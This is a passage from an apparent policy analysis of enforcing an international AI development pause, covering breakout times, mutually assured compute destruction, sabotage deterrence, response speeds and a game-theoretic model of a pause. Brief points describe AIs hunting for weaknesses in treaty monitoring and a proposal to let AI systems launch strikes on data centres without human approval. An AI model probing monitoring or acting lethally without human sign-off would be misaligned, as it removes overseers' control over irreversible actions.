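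The deal's starting date may matter more than any of these details. In the scenario, the deal begins about a year before AI can automate coding, and the authors think the situation with secret projects looks very good with that start. They would worry much more if the deal began deep into an intelligence explosion, with AI already doing the research.

Their forecasts have since moved towards that case. By November they expected AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. If they are right, a deal signed in 2029 would come about three years too late to match the scenario, and a secret project could start with much stronger models and less research left to do. If a race would have reached superintelligence in another three months instead of a year, every time in the table would be a quarter as long. The 500,000-chip project would need a little over three years against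 a leader with 20 million chips, and the 1.5-million-chip project about a year and a half.

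## Open breakout from Plan A's own data centres

Plan A holds back software but lets both countries keep building data centres, so a government could break the deal without hidden chips by using those data centres to race to superintelligence. Tom Davidson made this objection in July 2026 in *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, published by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI. The "dry tinder" is everything that builds up during the pause and would speed up an intelligence explosion if the deal collapsed.

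A violation like this might start out hidden among permitted work. Once the other parties noticed, it would become an overt breakout, and the state would still have all its declared chips.

### How a year shrinks to less than a day

In the scenario, the world's AI compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, which Davidson rounds to 100-fold over the three years. It grows roughly another 100-fold by 2040, after one more year at that pace and six slower ones.

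Under the AI Futures Project's rule, ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. A 100-fold increase is two tenfold steps, so the explosion goes 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast. A 10,000-fold increase is four steps, which gives 5⁴ = 625, and Davidson rounds this to about 600. The table below assumes the explosion would have taken a year with the chips of 2030.

| Start of | Compute compared with 2030 | Breakout time | Margin with 1 day to detect and 60 to respond | Margin if both together take 1 day |
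|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 365 days | +304 days | +364 days |
| 2033 | 100 times | 15 days | −46 days | +14 days |
| 2034 | 500 times | 5 days | −56 days | +4 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 14 hours | −60 days | −10 hours |

With a 60-day response, the margin reaches zero in the second half of 2031, less than two years into the build-out.

Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, accepts the basic point. In a July 2026 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he guesses that by 2033 a year's progress might take about a month.

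Under the earlier square-root assumption, the explosion would take 37 days in 2033 and about four days in 2040. If AI did all the research and progress were proportional to compute, it would take about four days in 2033 and under an hour in 2040.

The table's 2040 figure of an hour is probably too short, because some experiments can't be sped up by adding chips. If they made up 5% of the year's work, they alone would take 18 days, which is still much shorter than a 60-day response.

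The algorithms that companies publish under Plan A would also accumulate. The countries in the deal forbid the ones they judge too dangerous to use, and a state that broke the deal could start using all of those almost at once. If the forbidden algorithms already amounted to half of the year's work, the other half would take about a week in 2033.

More projects could also attempt a breakout, since one goal of Plan A is for dozens of companies to catch up with the leaders. Suppose each capable project has a 1% chance of trying each year. Over ten years, the chance of at least one attempt is 18% with two projects and 87% with 20. Any project that fears another will try also has a reason to move first.

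How much harm this does depends on what would have happened without a deal. Davidson notes that if an intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one could hardly be much worse. But if the risk of extinction were only 10%, and a shortage of compute would have prevented any explosion, the extra chips could cause one.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

Davidson raised the problem in response to a draft of the scenario. The AI Futures Project's answer is mutually assured compute destruction, under which each country can destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal.

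Kokotajlo describes two ways to arrange this. In the first, hardware locks stop American chips from working unless they keep receiving a code from China, and Chinese chips likewise need a code from the United States. In the second, the United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, so that each country's troops could seize the other's data centres. The staff would presumably wreck the chips before the troops arrived, so neither country would end up with them.

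Kokotajlo recommends using both, because a technical lock might have a back door. The foreign sites are also meant to keep the destruction of data centres from starting a world war, which would be much more likely if China had to fire missiles at data centres outside Washington. Mongolia and Canada are only examples. Kokotajlo thinks several countries would want to host the sites because it would give them influence over AI.

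Each country would keep a protected reserve about as large as its stock before the deal. Destruction should therefore return breakout time to roughly its 2030 level, though not completely, because everyone would still know the algorithms they had read.

The destruction would also have to be nearly complete. If 1% of the 2040 stock survived, the world would still have 100 times the compute of 2030, and breakout would take 15 days. A country could rebuild quickly if it still had working chip factories, or billions of robots to build new ones. Plan A therefore puts factories and robots in special zones within the rival's reach. According to Davidson, carrying out the threat would destroy most of the physical economy.

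### Detecting a violation within hours

Davidson has three doubts about whether the threat would work. If detection took days, the explosion might be over by then. Even if the explosion were only halfway through, the cheater could copy its models and methods out just before losing its data centres, which would give it a large head start in the race to rebuild. It could also have millions of expert-level AIs searching for weaknesses in the monitoring. Davidson suggests that AI systems everywhere should refuse such work, but concedes that people who want to strengthen the monitoring also need to study its weaknesses.

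Kokotajlo's reply relies on Plan A's research transparency. A public website would show the logs of research data centres in real time, so rival companies and foreign governments could see a dangerous project as soon as it began. With monthly audits, a cheater could work undetected for up to a month. Auditors might also fail to recognise a dangerous training run that the company described as safety research, whereas a competitor would have the expertise and the motive to expose it.

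This is a good answer if the company records its work honestly, but it doesn't deal with false logs, which are Davidson's worry. The public logs also leave out data centres that serve customers, which governments would have to monitor.

Even accurate logs may not show whether a project is dangerous. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where radar can show that missiles are in the air. The equivalent for AI would be a panel of experts who often disagree, and any disagreement would lengthen detection time.

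In the scenario, for example, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that learns while it works. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want a ban, and the two presidents argue until they agree to one. Breakout would take about four months at that point, which leaves some time to resolve a dispute, but by 2034 it would take about five days.

Kokotajlo agrees that the danger might be ambiguous. The authors worry most that regulators will approve something dangerous by mistake, and Kokotajlo thinks any plan that allows superintelligence has this problem.

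### Destroying the chips within hours

A state planning a breakout would prepare for the response. It could secretly disable the locks on its chips, disrupt the other side's armed forces and fly in troops to defend its data centres. Davidson suggests banning a country's military from the area around its data centres, which would at least slow the arrival of troops.

Using both mechanisms helps most if they fail independently. If each had a 90% chance of working in time, both would then fail only 1% of the time. But a state that had spent years preparing would try to defeat both, so their failures might not be independent.

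A third power makes the arrangement harder. Suppose Europe catches up and puts some of its data centres within reach of the United States and the rest within reach of China. The United States could destroy only part of Europe's compute and would have to trust China to destroy the rest. If China and Europe broke the deal together, the United States couldn't stop them.

Kokotajlo expects long arguments over who gets to destroy what, and thinks it quite possible that the negotiations would fail because of them.

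### Would a government go through with it?

Davidson worries most about this kind of breakout. The fear of retaliation that keeps nuclear powers from attacking each other would here protect the cheater. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would expect to lose its own in return. It could avoid that loss by leaving the American data centres alone and joining the race.

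The likely balance of power afterwards gives China another reason to hold back. In the scenario's 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's compute and China has 20%, but the protected reserves follow the older pattern, with 80% in the United States and 8% in China. Destroying everything else would reduce China's compute from a little over half of America's to a tenth. By the 0.7-power rule, Chinese research would fall from about two thirds of the American speed to a fifth. The Americans would also already be ahead and might have saved copies of their new models.

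If China broke the deal, destruction would increase the United States' lead from less than two to one to ten to one. The threat is therefore more credible against China than against the United States, even though both would suffer enormous economic losses.

China could see this before signing and ask for a larger reserve. If its reserve were half the size of America's, China could still do research at about 60% of the American speed after the destruction, but the world's protected stock would be about a third larger.

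China would still gain something by destroying the chips. The American project would again need about a year instead of a day, and China could use that year to negotiate or to attack the reserves. This gives China a strong reason to destroy the chips if it expects to lose the race anyway or fears that nobody will be able to control the winner's AI. It has much less reason if it thinks it might win or that the American project is probably safe.

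Davidson has the opposite worry, that if nobody destroys anything, China would enter a new race in a far stronger position than it has now. Plan A brings China much closer to the United States in compute, and publication gives it the leading algorithms. He thinks a Chinese victory could lead to a single global dictator. Even after destruction, China would keep the algorithms and probably the latest chip technology. Kokotajlo replies that the United States keeps its lead in compute throughout the scenario.

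Kokotajlo says the authors want destroying the data centres to be very costly, so that governments would do it only against something even worse. If it were cheap, governments might threaten it over a tariff instead of handling such smaller disputes by ordinary diplomacy.

According to the critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, governments might not be so restrained. If China's economy came to depend less on chips than America's, China might destroy both countries' chips to get ahead. An unstable president might do it for no good reason. Leaders who thought about these possibilities might refuse to sign. The project replies that research transparency and the threat of destruction, even without detailed rules for settling disputes, would be much better than the present situation.

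Kokotajlo also concedes that the threat could fail. In his example, a new American president favours faster AI, and companies that have made real progress on safety announce that they can now build superintelligence safely. Other countries are unsure, but not frightened enough to wreck their economies, so the United States goes ahead. Kokotajlo thinks this would still be better than having no deal, because the world would have had several more years to study the risks. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, a reply to another critic, similarly argues that any race after Plan A would be easier to manage, since governments would already have mechanisms for slowing down.

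Those extra years are valuable, but they don't lengthen the breakout. A government that deliberated for three days in 2034 would use up more than half its time. Davidson's possible solution is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres when they detect a violation, without human approval. This would remove the hesitation but make false alarms far more dangerous. Even a 0.1% monthly chance of a false alarm adds up to about 11% over ten years, and a single false alarm could destroy most of the economy.

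### Freezing chips and letting software advance

Davidson leans towards reversing the plan, at least at first, so that countries would ban new AI chips and chip factories but let software improve slowly. If the deal then broke down, a state that wanted to race would have to build its chips and data centres first, which takes months or years and is easy to see.

The main drawback of a freeze on compute is safety. Companies with plenty of compute can run very large models that reason in ordinary language, which people can read. They would be under pressure to give this up if the stock were fixed, and to use "neuralese", a more efficient way of reasoning in internal numbers that people can't read. A safety method that made AI take ten times as much compute to run might also be practical within a year or two under Plan A, but not under a freeze.

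Kokotajlo adds that software progress is hard to reverse, and that new designs are more likely to break existing safety methods than larger versions of old designs are. Davidson accepts that software is more likely to leak to secret projects, and suggests tightening security and using algorithms that work only at large scale or on particular chips.

So the choice depends partly on whether countries fear a secret project more than an open breakout. In the earlier example, 500,000 hidden chips needed 13 years to do what a leading company with 20 million could do in one. If Plan A multiplied the company's chips by 100, the company could do the same work in 15 days. It could then overtake the secret project soon after anyone found it, which would make the project much less threatening. But the company could also complete a breakout of its own in 15 days.

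| By 2040 | Overt breakout | Secret project with 500,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A's growth in compute | 14 hours | 13 years |
| Chips frozen at the 2030 level, with half the remaining research done lawfully | Up to 6 months | Up to 6.5 years, if it copies everything |

The figures in the second row are upper limits, because better AI would also speed up the remaining research. They still suggest that a freeze gives up a good deal of protection against secret projects in return for much more protection against an open race.

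Davidson's strongest argument for starting with a freeze is that it is easier to undo. If software proved too dangerous, countries could build more chips later. If they built the chips first and then found that they couldn't detect violations or destroy data centres fast enough, they would have to scrap very expensive equipment, and few owners would agree to that.

Kokotajlo calls the alternative very reasonable and would be happy with it. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, someone who had worked on the scenario proposed a similar idea, with tight limits on the supply of compute while algorithms continued to advance. The commenter thought that in many cases this alone would gain 15 to 30 years. That is far longer than the table suggests, and it holds only if a shortage of chips greatly slows software research.

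Countries could also let compute grow, but only as far as they could respond in time. If the explosion would take *T*₀ with the original chips, and detection and response take *D* and *R*, the 0.7-power rule gives the largest safe increase in compute:

$$G = \left(\frac{T_0}{D+R}\right)^{1/0.7}$$

With a *T*₀ of one year, one day for detection and 60 days for the response, compute could grow about 13-fold before the margin disappeared. If detection and response together took a week, it could grow about 280-fold. Even if they took a single day, the limit would be about 4,600-fold, which is less than Plan A's 10,000-fold growth. A treaty could start near the 13-fold limit and allow more chips only after the parties had shown in exercises that they could detect a violation and shut down the data centres faster. Exercises can't test whether a government would be willing to shut them down in a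 real crisis, so the limit should assume a slower response than the equipment allows.

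## Which responses could act in time

Most of the examples so far have allowed 60 days for a response without specifying what the response would be. Governments have answered some past violations within hours and others only after years. They often prefer slow responses such as sanctions, because these are much less likely than air strikes to start a war.

Response time is the time governments need to confirm the evidence, decide what to do, and act, plus the time the action takes to have an effect. Detection time already includes persuading the other parties that a violation has happened, so confirming the evidence here means only the final checks before a particular action, such as making sure the chips are in a building proposed as a bombing target.

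In Israel's 2007 strike on a Syrian nuclear reactor, the first two parts, confirming and deciding, took six months, and the raid took a few hours. In March, Israeli intelligence obtained photographs from inside a building in the desert, which showed a nearly finished reactor. Israel shared them with the United States in April and asked it to bomb the site. American analysts were confident that it was a reactor but much less confident that Syria had a weapons programme, and President Bush declined in July. Israeli aircraft destroyed the building on 6 September, which was still in time because Syria had not yet started the reactor.

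### Sabotage as a standing threat

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to treat AI projects in a similar way. They argue that a major power would sabotage a rival's AI project before it gave the rival a decisive advantage, and that a rival who expected this would hold back. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It can work without a treaty, though they think inspections and joint off-switches would make it more stable. Plan A's threat to destroy data centres is a more formal version of the same idea.

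The responses escalate from spying and covert sabotage, such as secretly spoiling a training run, to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and then wider hostilities. Escalating in steps gives the rival several chances to stop, but it also takes time. A government that made three attempts short of an air strike, and waited two weeks after each, would reach the air strike on day 42. In the earlier example, a training run on 660,000 chips at one site would finish on day 44.

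Sabotage also requires a rival to detect the project. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a state could conceal its data centres or spread the training across many sites. Even if the state worked in the open, a rival might misjudge how capable its AI was. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) calls this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know whether anybody had crossed the line that would trigger sabotage. A treaty that grants inspections from the start avoids the problem, so the threat of sabotage makes more sense as a way to enforce an agreement than as a substitute for one.

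Critics also doubt that the line would be clear. Hendrycks has suggested drawing it at thousands of AIs doing AI research with no human help. MIRI objects that this is about the latest point at which anyone could react, and that a state could approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. The pace of progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in the year to October 2026, and it would be hard to say when in that year a rival should have objected. Mazarr also sees no obvious threshold in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the US think tank RAND.

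Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that under most projections rivals would have months to years between fully automated research and superintelligence. They add that a vague line can still deter. American generals have said that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. A rival would also learn from small early attacks that it was getting close to the line.

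Vague red lines probably do deter, but they slow the response because the government has to work out during the crisis whether the rival has crossed one. The breakout time of months or years also depends on how many chips the rival has. With the stocks that Plan A allows, breakout would take about five days by 2034.

### How much damage is enough

Sabotage buys time only in proportion to what it destroys. If an attack destroys a share *f* of a project's chips when the training run has *t* days left, it delays the run by

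$$\text{delay} = t \times \frac{f}{1-f}$$

MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have reached. An attack that destroyed the same share of the chips halfway through the 289-day training run from the earlier examples would delay the run by about 18 days. To delay it by a year, the attack would have to destroy about 72% of the chips.

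Corrupting the model instead of the hardware might achieve even less, since developers watch training closely and can go back to a saved copy. MIRI's author has taken part in war games in which the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects, and has not yet seen the sabotage halt development. Both sides usually continued, but more slowly.

Hendrycks and Khoja are more optimistic about physical attacks. Frontier data centres cost billions of dollars and are hard to put underground because they give off so much heat, and powerful states could block the supply of new chips for months or years. But Mazarr thinks that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets without nuclear weapons. The number of targets will also grow if better training methods let projects use smaller sites. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives this as one reason to expect any deterrence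 of this kind to be temporary.

The attacker must also be able to bear the consequences. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which allowed for a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, and they think China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that racing for superintelligence is itself the aggressive act, and that governments will come to see it that way. Perhaps they will, but a government planning its response now would have to expect retaliation under current norms. After destroying a Syrian reactor in 2007, Israel reduced the risk of retaliation by saying nothing in public, which let Syria deny the loss, but no government could keep strikes on hundreds of data centres secret.

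Hendrycks and Khoja quote a simpler objection from analysts at RAND. A state loses about as much by stopping a project voluntarily as by having it sabotaged, so a determined state might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state would still have to spend heavily on protecting itself, and that its refusal to negotiate would make its intentions plain. That spending might delay a breakout, but it would also make the project harder to stop.

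*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's review of this debate, estimates the probability of each step in the argument, assuming the United States is the leader. It gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave China nearly powerless. If so, there is a 60% chance that China would attack hard enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25%. These estimates are one researcher's judgments, but a treaty that relied on sabotage alone would need much better odds. A treaty could improve the odds by settling in advance what counts as a violation and what the other parties may do in response.

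### Inspections, sanctions and export controls

Milder responses carry less risk of war, but most of them take effect slowly. A demand for inspection is the quickest to make. MIRI's draft treaty allows a total of six days for an explanation and access to the site, but the Executive Council must also agree, and the draft sets no deadline for that. While the inspectors wait to enter, other parties can search vehicles leaving the site. The inspection only produces evidence, so the training run continues unless the state gives in or somebody stops it.

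Governments can impose sanctions within days, but sanctions can take years to work and may not work at all. The UN Security Council voted for sanctions five days after North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, and North Korea went on testing. The Council first imposed sanctions on Iran that December, but Iran did not accept limits until November 2013. In those seven years it went from a few hundred centrifuges to more than 10,000. Under the 2015 deal's procedure, restoring the sanctions would have taken at least 65 days, but in practice it took more than six years. China and the United States could each veto UN sanctions against themselves.

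Export controls act on the right target, but new controls leave a state's existing chips running. Suppose a state starts the 289-day run, other states cut off its supply of chips on the first day, and half of its chips wear out every five years. The run then takes 306 days, only 17 days longer. If the state's stock would otherwise have doubled in a year, the run would have taken 231 days, so the cut-off delays it by 75 days. Controls delay a slow project much more. A run that would take four years with a constant stock would take almost six, and one that would take more than about seven years with a constant stock would never finish without better methods.

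These figures assume a perfect cut-off, which smuggling makes unlikely. Legal sales can also continue. For a year after the first US controls on China in 2022, Nvidia sold modified chips there that stayed within the limits.

### Cyberattacks and air strikes

The United States and Israel reportedly started work on Stuxnet by about 2006, and most of the damage to Iran's centrifuges came around the beginning of 2010. Iran replaced the broken ones within a year. A cyberattack built from scratch would therefore be too slow for most AI breakouts. Malware already planted in a rival's data centres could act within hours, but a state would have to plant it while the rival was still keeping the agreement. If the rival found it, the agreement might not survive.

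Air strikes also depend on preparation. In June 2025 the United States joined Israel's attack on Iran nine days after it began, but both countries had been studying the targets for years. In 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating with UN weapons inspectors on 31 October, and American and British aircraft began bombing on 16 December, 46 days later. The two governments had called off an attack in November when Iraq seemed to relent. A country cheating on an AI agreement could also gain a few weeks by seeming to relent.

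Strikes can also leave the attacker knowing less about what remains. UN inspectors did not return to Iraq until November 2002, and inspectors still cannot account for Iran's enriched uranium. If a strike on a data centre missed some of the chips, the attacker might lose track of them when it most needed to know where they were.

### Restarting one's own programme

The other parties can also respond to a violation by restarting their own AI development. They can do this without finding the hidden chips or persuading anybody else to act. Gan's model of a pause relies on this response. The closest precedent is the end of the nuclear test moratorium in 1961. The Soviet Union announced on 30 August that it would resume testing, and tested a bomb two days later. President Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, and the first took place on 15 September. But the United States was not ready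 to resume tests in the atmosphere until 25 April 1962. By then the Soviet Union had completed dozens, including the largest nuclear test ever.

A country whose chips were still running permitted models could probably restart training within weeks. It would need much longer if its researchers had moved to other jobs or it had destroyed its best models, as some proposals require. Restarting can keep a cheater from getting ahead, but if the worry is that nobody could control a superintelligence, a second project adds to the danger.

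*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) instead proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient before any crisis. Such preparations need no response time, but they too would do little against an AI that nobody controlled.

The table gives rough times for each response. They are judgments based on a few cases, most of them nuclear.

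| Response | Confirm | Decide | Act | Take effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for inspection | Days | 5 days, plus the Council's debate | 1 day | Only if the state then stops |
| Sanctions | Days to weeks | 5 days to 6 years | Days to weeks | Years, or never |
| Export controls | Weeks | Months | Days | Years |
| Cyberattack | Weeks | Weeks | Hours if planted in advance, 3–4 years if not | At once, until the state repairs the damage |
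| Military strike | Weeks to months | Weeks to months | Hours to days | At once, for the buildings hit |
| Restarting one's own programme | Days | About a week | 10 days to 8 months | Once the cheater can no longer get ahead |

### Orders to a company at home

A government can act far faster on a company under its own laws. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced the same day that the company was disabling both models for every customer. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs an export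 licence and does not require a new regulation.

The government acted quickly partly because it spent little time agreeing on the evidence with Anthropic. The company complained that the letter gave no details and that officials had only verbally described the problem, a way around Fable's safeguards. It argued that other public models could do the same things. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to the German broadcaster DW, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that Fable 5 was back online the next day.

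If a company broke an AI treaty without its government's approval, that government could probably stop it within a day or two. The June order covered access to finished models, not training, but an order to halt a training run would be just as easy to send. This doesn't help if the government itself is cheating or secretly welcomes what the company is doing.

### What MIRI's draft would permit

MIRI's draft relies on what it calls protective actions against a government, including cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Any party may take them if it has credible evidence that somebody is building superintelligence in violation of the treaty. A country that has left the treaty remains a legitimate target. The attacker must say publicly what it is attacking, why, and what would make it stop. It may not use the attack to seize territory or change a government. The other parties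 promise not to retaliate against a measured action, and the Executive Council reviews it afterwards.

Scher and colleagues think spelling this out makes the threat more credible and harder to abuse. It also removes a step from the decision, because a country can act without the Council's permission. The United States and China can each veto an inspection at home, so a suspected site in either country is formally easier to bomb than to inspect. Removing that veto would be safer than leaving governments to act on their own intelligence reports.

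Under the draft, countries should also try sanctions and appeals to the UN first, except in an emergency. Sanctions can take years to work, so almost any breakout fast enough to worry about would count as an emergency. The promise not to retaliate is even weaker, because it depends on a state that has already broken the treaty keeping that clause while its data centres are being bombed.

### Evidence that officials explain away

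Good evidence and a fast weapon are not enough if leaders don't want to believe the evidence. Officials who negotiated an agreement may be reluctant to announce that it has failed, and a president who would have to risk a war has good reason to hope for an innocent explanation. In some of the failures the AI Futures Project imagines for Plan A, the monitoring works, but officials misjudge or play down the risk. Britain, France and Germany held off restoring sanctions on Iran for years because they hoped to save the 2015 deal.

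Hesitation can also be reasonable. Suppose one in 50 suspected sites is a secret project, and a check flags 90% of the secret projects and 5% of the innocent sites. After one positive check, a site has only a 27% chance of being a secret project, so a government that bombed it would probably be bombing an innocent site. A second positive result from an independent check raises the chance to 87%, and a third raises it to 99%. If each check took ten days, an official who asked for two more would delay the response by 20 days. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether that official was being careful or stalling.

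Negotiators can reduce the problem by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. One positive check could trigger steps that are easy to reverse, such as pausing a data centre for a week, while a strike would need several positive checks. The first steps should happen automatically, unlike the restoration of sanctions under the Iran deal, which some government had to start. If a chip licence lapsed unless the other parties renewed it, officials would have to take responsibility for letting a suspected cheater continue.

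The final table matches responses to breakout times, assuming that detection takes up little of the breakout time. If detection takes up most of it, a breakout time of years may leave only months to respond, so the row for months is the better guide.

| Breakout time | Could work in time | Probably too late |
|---|---|---|
| Days | Chip licences that lapse within hours or a few days; a government's order to its own company; a cyberattack planted in advance, if it disables most of the chips | Inspections, sanctions, export controls, and any strike that leaders have not already prepared and agreed on |
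| Months | The responses above; an inspection followed by a strike; restarting one's own programme, if staff and chips are ready | Sanctions, new export controls, and a cyberattack built from scratch |
| Years | The responses above; export controls; a cyberattack built from scratch, if breakout takes four years or more | Sanctions, unless breakout takes most of a decade |

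## Unequal rivals and a shrinking window: Gan's model of a pause

A country that responds to cheating by restarting its own AI programme keeps its lead only if it restarts before the cheater catches up. Gan works out how long the cheater would need to catch up, how that time shrinks while both countries comply with the agreement, and when the agreement stops being worthwhile.

In the model, a leading country and a follower six months behind it stop improving their AI for 36 months. The leader stops when AI can automate the engineering work of building AI. Both countries keep doing safety research and adding chips. The forbidden capability is anything better than the leader's frozen AI, so the follower's breakout time is the time it needs to catch up.

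### How long a follower needs to catch up

Gan takes the starting figures from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which estimates that China is four to eight months behind the United States but would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. Catching up would take longer than the current gap because much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using American methods, and halted companies would stop producing new models and methods.

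Let *G* be the gap between the two countries, *a* the speed of the follower's own research, and *δ* the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader. Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks at a rate of *a* + *δG*. If the gap starts at *G*₀, the follower closes it in

$$T = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1+\frac{\delta G_0}{a}\right)$$

Suppose the gap is 100 points and the follower at first gains 16.7 points a month, a rate that would cover the gap in six months. About 13.3 of those points come from learning and 3.4 from its own research. The gains from learning shrink with the gap, falling to 6.7 points a month when the gap has halved and almost nothing near the end, so the follower takes 12 months, twice as long as its lag suggests.

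In Gan's full model, the follower also speeds up as its compute grows, and learning supplies 81% of its progress at the start. Nobody has measured that share. Gan infers it from the two estimates above, and it is sensitive to both. If catching up still took a year, the simple formula would give a share of 94% for a four-month lag and 58% for an eight-month lag.

### Why the time shrinks

Gan assumes that each country's compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so research speed doubles every year. A secret project that starts a year into the pause can do its own research twice as fast as one that starts on the first day. Its catch-up time falls by less than half because, in the model, learning from the leader doesn't depend on compute. Catching up takes 12 months for a project that starts on the first day, 8.6 months for one that starts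 after a year and 5.7 months for one that starts after two years.

The capability gap stays the same, so a government that watched only the gap would think it was as safe as on the day it signed. Inspectors who always found a secret project within ten months would be fast enough at signing, but a year later they would be more than a month too late.

The decline in catch-up time comes entirely from growth in compute. If both countries froze their chip stocks, as Davidson suggests, catch-up time would stay constant. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity would also help, raising the starting catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3 and slowing the later decline. Halving what the follower learns from the leader raises the starting catch-up time to 14.9 months, so better security at the leading companies could also lengthen it. Plan A, which makes companies publish their research,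 would shorten it.

### What each country gains and loses

Gan then asks whether two self-interested governments would sign and keep such an agreement. Each government values survival at 1 and full control over the outcome at 4, and it expects half of that control unless one side gets away with cheating. Developing AI reduces a government's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. These values and the risks of catastrophe below are illustrative.

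| What the two countries do | Risk of catastrophe | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10% | 2.5 each |
| One cheats and the other never responds | 20% | 3.2 for the cheater, 0.6 for the other |
| Both race | 40% | 1.0 each |

For example, a country in a mutual pause has a 90% chance of getting survival and half the control, which are together worth 3. Pausing subtracts 0.2, so the country's expected value is 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5.

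Without monitoring, each country does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.0. Monitoring can change this. The leader proposes a rate of monitoring, *m*, measured in findings per month, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it accepts, each country gives up 27*m* and then decides whether to cheat. If only one cheats and the other finds out in time, the honest country restarts, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6.

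Let *w* be the window in which a finding is still useful, which is breakout time minus response time. Honesty pays if

$$3.2\,e^{-mw} + 1.0\,(1-e^{-mw}) \le 2.5$$

which requires *mw* to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. This is the deterrence condition, and it means that a shorter window needs more monitoring. The participation condition limits how much monitoring the countries will accept. A mutual pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring, and *m* can't exceed 1.5/27, or 0.0556.

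Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The table assumes that the leader can restart immediately.

| Months into the pause | Window | Findings needed per month | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
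| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window shrinks to 6.89 months in month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but each country would rather race than pay for monitoring.

### Cheaper monitoring and faster responses

The final date moves a lot with the cost of monitoring and the time needed to restart.

| Cost of monitoring | Restart at once | One month to restart | Two months to restart |
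|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Month 31.8 | Month 30.6 | Month 25.4 |
| Gan's main case | Month 18.9 | Month 14.8 | Month 10.9 |
| Double | Never worth signing | Never worth signing | Never worth signing |

If the cost is halved, an agreement with an immediate restart effectively lasts its full term. After month 31.8, the pause is scheduled to end before a cheater could catch up. In the main case, each month of delay in restarting shortens the agreement by about four months. The 60-day response in the earlier examples would end the agreement within its first year.

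The countries can also make the pause itself more valuable by agreeing that the follower will do as much safety research as the leader. If they can verify this, Gan estimates that the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause falls by about a third. Applying that cut to the 10% risk in the game extends the agreement to month 25.5, assuming that verifying the research adds little to the cost of monitoring.

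### A deterred cheater and a stopped one

In Gan's model, monitoring deters cheating by keeping the chance of catching a cheat in time at 32% throughout the pause. This is enough because a country that gets caught loses 1.5, while one that succeeds gains only 0.7.

Stopping most cheats would cost far more. To have a 90% chance of catching one in time, the countries would need 0.19 findings a month at the start of the pause. That would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. If they spent the most they were willing to, they would have a 49% chance. To make a 90% chance affordable, monitoring would have to be about 70% cheaper at the start and 86% cheaper by month 24.

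Gan's dates therefore show how long a calculating government would choose to comply, not how long the other country could reliably stop it from cheating.

### When the rivals are closer together

At the same level of capability, the follower in Gan's model does its own research at 13% of the leader's speed, which is the speed the square-root rule gives for 1.7% of the leader's compute. In the table, the follower is still six months behind, but it depends less on learning from the leader and more on its own research.

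| Follower's research speed, compared with the leader's | Share of initial progress from learning | Catch-up time at signing | Catch-up time after two years | Agreement lasts until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 81% | 12.0 months | 5.7 months | Month 18.9 |
| 27% | 61% | 9.1 months | 3.6 months | Month 8.0 |
| 42% | 41% | 7.6 months | 2.6 months | Month 2.5 |
| 71% | None | 6.0 months | 1.7 months | Never worth signing |
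| 100% | None | 4.4 months | 1.2 months | Never worth signing |

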